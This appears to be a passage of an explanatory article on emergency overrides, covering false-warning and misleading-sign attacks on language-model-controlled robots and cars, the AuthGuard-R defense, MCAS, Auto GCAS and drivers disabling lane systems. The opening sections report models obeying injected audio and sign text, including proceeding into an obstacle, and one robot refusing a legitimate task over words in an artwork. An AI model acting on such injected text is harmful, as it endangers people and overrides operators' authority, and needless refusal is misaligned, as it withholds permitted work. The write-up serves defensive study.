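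False warnings were often more effective in longer conversations. In four-turn conversations, Qwen stopped in 87.0% of the turns that contained a warning, compared with 28.2% for single decisions. The warnings disrupted Qwen in 99.5% of the turns that contained them, if disruption includes false alerts and pauses to acknowledge the warning. The model's earlier remarks about safety stay in the conversation and seem to make it more likely to stop again.

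Safety training does not seem to be the cause. A version of Qwen modified to undo that training stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original. Steinberg and Gal think the behavior comes from the model's general tendency to follow instructions.

### Defenses that also block real warnings

The easiest defense is to tell the model to be more suspicious. Steinberg and Gal compared seven sets of standing instructions, using the five most effective warnings:

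| Instruction to the model | Stops caused by false warnings (average of four models) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 67.6% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% |
| Check each warning against the camera image | 30.6% |
| Slow down and ask the operator instead of stopping | 24.2% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22.0% |
| Ignore all warnings in the audio | 11.7% |
| Require three warnings within five seconds | 9.1% |

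The rule about registered voices hardly helped, because the model can't recognize a voice from a transcript. Other instructions prevented some stops but led to other interruptions instead. When Steinberg and Gal told Qwen to ignore audio warnings, it stopped in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. Qwen often interrupted its work even without an attack, so the false warnings raised its total disruption rate by only 31.5 percentage points.

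The defenses that suppressed responses to false warnings also suppressed responses to real ones. When instructed to ignore audio, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards. A true warning and a false one can use the same words, so no rule based on the words alone can separate them.

It is less clear how much of this loss the instruction caused, because descriptions of a hazard, unlike direct orders to stop, rarely stopped the models anyway. Averaged over all models and instructions, no description stopped them in more than 11% of trials.

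Comparing the warning with the camera image can help if the hazard would be visible. The models tended to disregard warnings that the image contradicted. But a forward-facing camera can't confirm that someone is lying behind the robot.

The study tested decisions in generated scenes, without a physical robot, and newer models may respond differently. An attacker close enough to shout could often stop a robot more easily by standing in its way. A bigger concern is an attacker who takes over a transcription service and sends false warnings to a whole fleet.

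### Obeying the wrong sign

Models that read signs can follow misleading text and ignore genuine warnings in the same environment. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this "trust boundary confusion", because the model can't reliably tell which text in a scene has authority over it. In one of their edited street scenes, the user told the car to drive ahead, but the model followed a direction to turn right in a roadside advertisement. In another, it ignored a "Road Closed" sign and drove on.

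A real robot arm also made both mistakes. It moved a toy despite a handwritten notice that the paint was wet, and it refused a legitimate task because a nearby artwork contained words about stopping. These are individual examples and don't show how often either mistake occurs.

Text can also make a model abandon a protective stop. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put an obstacle directly in front of a robotic vehicle and printed signs designed to mislead its controlling model. In tests on images from the vehicle's camera, GPT-4o decided to proceed in 87.8% of trials with a sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with a sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. The rates for InternVL were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign. One explanation generated by GPT-4o included the risk of a collision but still gave the sign as the reason to proceed.

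A filter that removes all text would prevent this, but it would also remove real road signs. Chang, Xue and colleagues tested such a filter with an image-editing program rather than a vehicle, and it blocked every instruction in the images, whether misleading or helpful.

The alternative defense uses the model three times. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the scene, the second classifies them as legitimate constraints or attempts to redirect the task, and the third plans the action. In the simplest test, the editing program followed 99% of helpful instructions and 1.1% of misleading ones with the defense, compared with 55.9% and 7.8% without it.

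If each call took one second, a car at 14 m/s would travel 42 m before it had a plan, so this method is too slow for emergency braking. It still relies on plausibility, so a fake "Road Closed" sign in front of an open road would probably pass because its wording is not suspicious.

### Keeping the stop away from the language model

A more reliable solution is to give the most urgent decisions to a separate safety channel. Distance sensors, force limits and the emergency stop button connect directly to a simple controller, and the language model can't cancel a stop. The lidar monitor on Zhou and colleagues' walking robot worked this way. In the experiment by Burbano and colleagues, such a monitor, if working, would have kept the vehicle from hitting the obstacle regardless of the text on the sign.

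Many harmful instructions involve no physical danger. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that is taking medicine to nurse station 101 when its camera reads a notice redirecting all deliveries to station 103. The route to station 103 is safe, so a safety monitor would allow the trip even though nobody with authority has changed the destination.

In their design, the operator signs a digital description of the mission, which lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits. A program that contains no language model compares each proposed action with this description, and a separate check determines whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if the action passes both checks. The design also limits what each source of information can do:

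| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Create or change the mission |
| Authorized supervisor | Approve exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted sensors | Update facts such as the robot's position |
| Text in camera images, nearby speech, documents | Provide information, but not change the mission |
| Language model | Propose actions |

The robot can therefore stop and ask about the notice, but it can't go to station 103 until an operator signs a new mission.

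Emergencies may require actions that the mission doesn't include. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorizing a few such actions in advance, each under narrow conditions. The robot could stop moving, release dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help. Even these actions can be wrong in some situations, such as when letting go would mean releasing a patient the robot is supporting.

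A preliminary test of AuthGuard-R included 240 attempts to divert two language models from their missions. The models proposed an unauthorized action in 109 of these attempts, and AuthGuard-R blocked all 109. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed such actions in about a fifth of the attempts made on it and Qwen2.5 7B in most of them, so the protection did not depend on a resistant model. In a separate test, AuthGuard-R accepted all seven legitimate actions, but with so few trials, it could still wrongly reject up to about a third of such actions.

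The perfect score is roughly what one would expect from a program that compares actions with a list, but the program fails when the list is wrong. In an early run, the operator intended the robot to return to base only if its battery was low, but the signed mission lacked that condition, so the program accepted an unjustified return. Once the researchers added the condition, the program rejected the same action. The tests did not use a physical robot or a simulator.

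Chepuri and Srivastava describe false emergencies as a threat but did not include them among the six types of attack they tried on the models. AuthGuard-R would probably help least against false emergencies. It can prevent a false warning from sending the robot somewhere else, but the warning can still stop the robot and keep it idle if stopping is authorized in advance and its conditions don't require confirmation from a trusted sensor.

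The distinction between protective overrides and exceptions suggests a rule for anything a machine reads or hears from an unverified source. Such a message may make the machine stop, slow down or ask for help, but it may not lift a limit or assign a new task. Under this rule, a car may stop for a "Road Closed" sign but may not follow directions from an advertisement. It may use a detour sign to help it choose among turns it is already allowed to make.

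### A stranger with a true warning

A true warning may come from someone without credentials. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication assumes a closed set of trusted people, such as the members of a household, and that this assumption fails on public streets and in disaster zones. A passerby who notices a child crawling under a delivery robot has no key or registered voice, and the robot may have no sensor covering the space underneath it.

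The robot should stop even if there is only a very small chance that the shout is true, because injuring the child would be much worse than a short needless stop.

The disruption from false shouts depends on how long each one stops the robot. If the robot stops for ten seconds to check its surroundings, a prankster who shouts once a minute takes up a sixth of its working time. If it waits for a technician after every shout, a single one could stop it for the afternoon. After several false warnings, the robot could ask a person to investigate instead of ignoring the next one, which might be real. But Steinberg and Gal warn that the person may eventually ignore the alerts too.

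Some true warnings require the machine to move. Suppose a driverless car has stopped on a railroad crossing and someone shouts that a train is coming. The shout alone shouldn't permit the car to break through a barrier, but it can make the car check for other evidence. The map shows that the car is on the tracks, the microphones may pick up the train's horn, and the cameras show whether the road ahead is clear. The car then moves based on its own sensors, so a false shout only makes it check.

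This doesn't work when the sensors can't confirm the danger. If a bystander shouts that the bridge under the car is about to collapse, the car may have no way to check. It can stop and call for help, but stopping is the wrong response if the bystander is right.

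## Who has the last word, and when the emergency mode ends

If a false alarm stops a machine, someone or something has to get it moving again. The designer of an override therefore has to decide whether a person can overrule it and what ends it. These decisions affect each other, because a pilot who can cancel an override has little real authority if it comes back a few seconds later.

### Four ways to divide authority

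When a person and a machine disagree about an emergency, the designer can let either one overrule the other. Two compromises are to let the person overrule the machine only after a delay, or only if a second person agrees.

| Who prevails | Where it helps | Where it harms |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | A worker presses "start" while a colleague is inside the guard, and the interlock ignores the command | A surgical robot's cart refuses to move, although its arm is no longer in the patient |
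| The person | A car brakes for a shadow, and the driver presses the accelerator and drives on | A disoriented pilot cancels a correct recovery from a dive |
| The person, after a delay | A British train that has passed a red signal keeps its brakes on for about a minute, so a startled driver can't simply carry on | The train has stopped in a tunnel that is filling with smoke |
| The person, if a second person agrees | A driver wants to pass a red signal, but the signaller knows that there is a train ahead | The radio has failed, and the driver can't reach the signaller |

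Who should have the last word depends largely on who is more likely to be right when the person and the system disagree. Suppose people cancel 90% of false activations and mistakenly cancel 5% of necessary ones. If only 30% of a car's emergency stops are necessary, about 2% of the stops that drivers cancel are necessary, so drivers should usually have the last word. If 99% of an aircraft's automatic recoveries are necessary, about 85% of the recoveries that pilots cancel are necessary, even though pilots judge as well as drivers. The case for making an override easy to cancel therefore weakens as the override becomes more reliable.

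A delay is useful only if the machine is safe while it waits. To be useful, a second person must know something the first doesn't and answer in time. An autonomous surgical robot should pause before an irreversible step so that the person in charge has time to act.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX handles differently from earlier 737s because its engines are larger and mounted farther forward. The Independent reports that Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it fly like other 737s. MCAS was a protective override against a stall. It pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, seemed dangerously high.

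On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated angle-of-attack sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. The plane fell into the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later, a similar malfunction caused a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157 people and led to the grounding of all 737 MAX planes, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

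Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019. The report contains 89 findings and does not attribute the crash to any single cause (Bellamy, 2019). The committee also criticized the airline's maintenance and the crew's performance, but three faults in the design of MCAS are especially relevant to other overrides.

MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors. Comparing them would have revealed that they disagreed. The software could not have determined which one was right, but it could have switched MCAS off and alerted the pilots, because a healthy plane in normal flight can do without MCAS.

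MCAS could also activate any number of times. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control columns, which adjust the horizontal tail. But if the sensor's angle reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. Errors can build up this way even when no single activation is hard to correct. If an override moves the tail by 2 units each time and the pilots reverse only 1.5 before it acts again, the tail is 5 units out of position after ten rounds.

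According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had not examined repeated false activations. It had followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing had rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", but the investigators found that the repeated activations and the pilots' actual responses did not fit that rating.

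The third fault was that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. Neither the flight manual nor the crews' training mentioned it, according to Newser's *737 Max Sensor Faulted in Lion Air Crash*. Pilots could in principle override it, because two cockpit switches cut the power to the automatic trim. The crew on the plane's previous flight had the same problem, used those switches and reached Jakarta safely, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help. The next crew had to work out what was happening while dealing with several other alerts.

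Albright (2019), a pilot, worries that blaming the design will obscure the need for better training. The earlier flight partly supports him, since its crew coped. But if an override is safe only when every crew quickly diagnoses a function they have never heard of, better training in general flying skills won't make it safe enough.

The version of MCAS that US regulators approved in November 2020 addresses all three faults. It compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, it activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots train for it. Pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column.

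### Taking control at the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes far more control from the pilot than MCAS did, but only for a few seconds. It is designed to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, usually because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such accidents cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

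The Air Force had tried warnings first. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains that pilots learned to ignore them because a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often comes when the pilot is about to pull up anyway. An automatic system can wait until the pilot could no longer avoid the collision.

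Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled level and pulled up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It compares this path with the highest points on a digital map of the terrain ahead. If the path touches the terrain, the system performs the maneuver and then returns control to the pilot.

Three requirements govern the design, in this order:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
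2. Do not impede: it must not keep pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. Avoid the collision.

The system stays inactive if preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or impede the mission. For example, it inhibits itself if it can't verify the readings of the aircraft's orientation, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes work on an open-source version. A faulty sensor therefore tends to cause a missed activation rather than a false one. A missed activation leaves the pilot no worse off than in an F-16 without the system, whereas a false maneuver near the ground could kill. Pilots can also switch the system off.

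To find out when pilots would consider a recovery a nuisance, the developers had them fly toward terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) defines the resulting "nuisance budget" as the time between the point when pilots would no longer regard a recovery as a nuisance and the point when even the hardest recovery would only just clear the ground.

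The system has to activate within this budget, whatever its errors. Suppose the budget is 1.5 seconds and the aircraft is losing 150 m of height per second. A map error of 30 m then uses up 0.2 seconds. If all the errors together exceeded the budget, the designers would have to accept some early or late recoveries, and under their order of priorities they would choose late ones. They aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened in the past.

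Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Two arrows on the pilot's display, which move toward each other as a recovery approaches, also helped. These pilots knew the system unusually well, so ordinary pilots may feel differently. One of the researchers, NASA's Mark Skoog, had also helped develop the system. The researchers warn that pilots who trust it too much might fly more aggressively and use the arrows to judge how low they can go.

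Pilots can cancel an Auto GCAS recovery, but they can't steer against it. In tests, an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of height if the pilot resisted the autopilot for just 0.3 seconds, Skoog says in an account published by the Dutch aerospace center NLR. The developers therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder, or cancel the recovery at once with a switch on the stick or a push of 19 pounds. Small movements by a disoriented pilot don't interfere with the recovery.

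*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the pilot's ability to intervene as part of doing no harm. This makes sense because the system can't account for every reason for flying low.

In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The company's website gives the same numbers in a text that still refers to 2020 as the future, so the count may be out of date. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. These numbers all come from the system's developers, who have to judge what would have happened without it. That judgment is fairly safe when an unconscious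 pilot is diving toward the ground. The numbers don't show how often the system activates falsely.

Israel is about to install the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s, and the US Navy plans to install it on two types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Light civilian aircraft can't climb as steeply as fighters, so their version also needs to turn left or right. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few nuisance activations in 61.3 hours of test flights with such a system. Even if there had been none, the tests would only show that they happen less than about once in 20 hours.

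An airliner concept described by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) would leave the pilots in charge for longer, taking over only after two levels of warning and then at least another six to nine seconds. Waiting makes false activations rarer, but the aircraft must still be able to clear the terrain when the wait ends.

### When the machine may start again

An emergency stop latches because the controller can't check whether the reason for the stop is gone. That reason could be a trapped hand, smoke or a strange noise, so a person has to check. According to the switch manufacturer IDEC, the current emergency-stop standard requires the instructions to say that someone must inspect the machine to find the reason for the stop before releasing the button.

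If the reset control were inside a robot's fenced area, someone could reset the robot while standing next to it. Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* cites a standard that requires the control to be outside the fence, in a safe position. If a corner of the area can't be seen from there, the designer can add a second button inside. A worker checks the corner, presses the inner button, leaves and presses the outer one within a set time.

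Automatic resumption is defensible when the sensor that triggered the stop can also detect that the danger has gone. If a laser scanner covers the whole floor around a robot, it can detect that a person has left, and the robot can start again. A light curtain, a row of beams across an entrance, may stop the robot equally well, but it detects people only while they are passing through. Once someone is inside, the beams are clear again, and a robot that restarted automatically could hit them.

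Before a machine resumes by itself, its software should check that:

- the trigger has gone, and has stayed away long enough to rule out a brief gap in detection
- the sensors that would trigger the next stop are working
- nobody is in the machine's path, including places its sensors don't cover
- the stop did not follow a collision or a fault in the machine itself
- no old commands are still waiting.

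If the software can't confirm every one of these checks, a person should decide. Cruise's robotaxi, which moved off a twentieth of a second after its first stop, failed at least two of them. A driverless car that has let an ambulance pass can usually complete every check without human help.

Automatic restarts should also have a limit. A robot that stops and restarts five times in ten minutes is probably stopping because of a problem it can't fix, such as a loose cable or a reflection. After the third stop, it could stay stopped until someone has inspected it. MCAS had no similar limit on how often it could activate.

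In some emergencies, the machine may have nobody to return control to. For example, a pilot may still be unconscious after an Auto GCAS recovery, although in one case a student pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder himself. Garmin's Autoland avoids this problem by keeping control until the plane is on the ground. It landed a plane safely in its first real emergency, according to *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025). An override that lasts until landing has to do much more than one that pulls up and hands back control, so more can fail.

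### Why people switch overrides off

A person who can't stop an override from activating needlessly may disable it. The best figures on this come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. Its researchers checked the settings of cars that owners had brought in for service. The figures mainly cover systems that respond when a car drifts out of its lane. Some of these are alarms that only warn the driver, while others steer or brake.

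The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017) reports that only a third of 184 Hondas had their lane warnings on, but all except one had their forward collision warning on. IIHS then checked 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers in 2016. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* reports that lane systems were on in 51% of them, compared with 93% for front crash prevention and 99% for blind spot monitoring. Drivers who had switched off their lane systems were more likely to find the warnings distracting and unnecessary.

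Many of these warnings are technically correct because the car is crossing a line, but the driver is changing lanes on purpose without using the turn signal. According to ITS International, others come from shifted lane markings at roadworks. Drivers count both as false alarms, so a developer who counts only sensor errors will underestimate how annoying the system is.

The systems' benefits may be modest partly because drivers switch them off. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* reports that lane departure warning reduced relevant crashes in the United States by 11% and those with injuries by 21%, compared with a 53% reduction in injury crashes for Volvos in Sweden. If only 51% of the American drivers had the warning on, and it did nothing for the rest, it would have prevented about 41% of injury crashes among those who used it, closing more than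 half of the gap with Sweden. But drivers who leave the warning on may also be more careful in other ways.

By 2024, the share of lane systems that were on had risen to 87%, Kelley Blue Book (2024) reports. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, based the newer figures on more than 2,000 vehicles from six manufacturers, all serviced around Washington, DC. The mix of cars had changed since 2016, so the comparison can't show which improvement made the difference. The studies suggest several remedies:

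- **Less intrusive signals.** Beeps seem to annoy drivers more than vibrations. Drivers left 70% of visual speed alerts on, but only 14% of audible ones, according to Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts*.
- **Acting instead of warning.** Drivers were more likely to leave on systems that guide the car back into its lane than systems that only warn them.
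- **A menu instead of a button.** In 2016, 86% of owners of the Volvo XC90 had its lane system on. Switching it off took several steps in a menu, as IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* describes. In the newer study, just over half of the vehicles worked this way, AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Study* reports.

Putting the off switch in a menu keeps more systems on but doesn't improve them. If an override activates falsely, a driver who has to search through a menu on the highway is in more danger than one who can press a button. Designers should therefore let drivers cancel a false activation at once, for instance by steering or pressing the accelerator, while disabling the system can take several steps and last only until the next trip.

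Automatic reactivation would annoy a driver whose car brakes under the same bridge every morning. If the driver cancels the system several times in the same place, the car could offer to send the recordings to the manufacturer. The driver should still be able to keep the system off, with a warning light on, until a workshop has fixed it.
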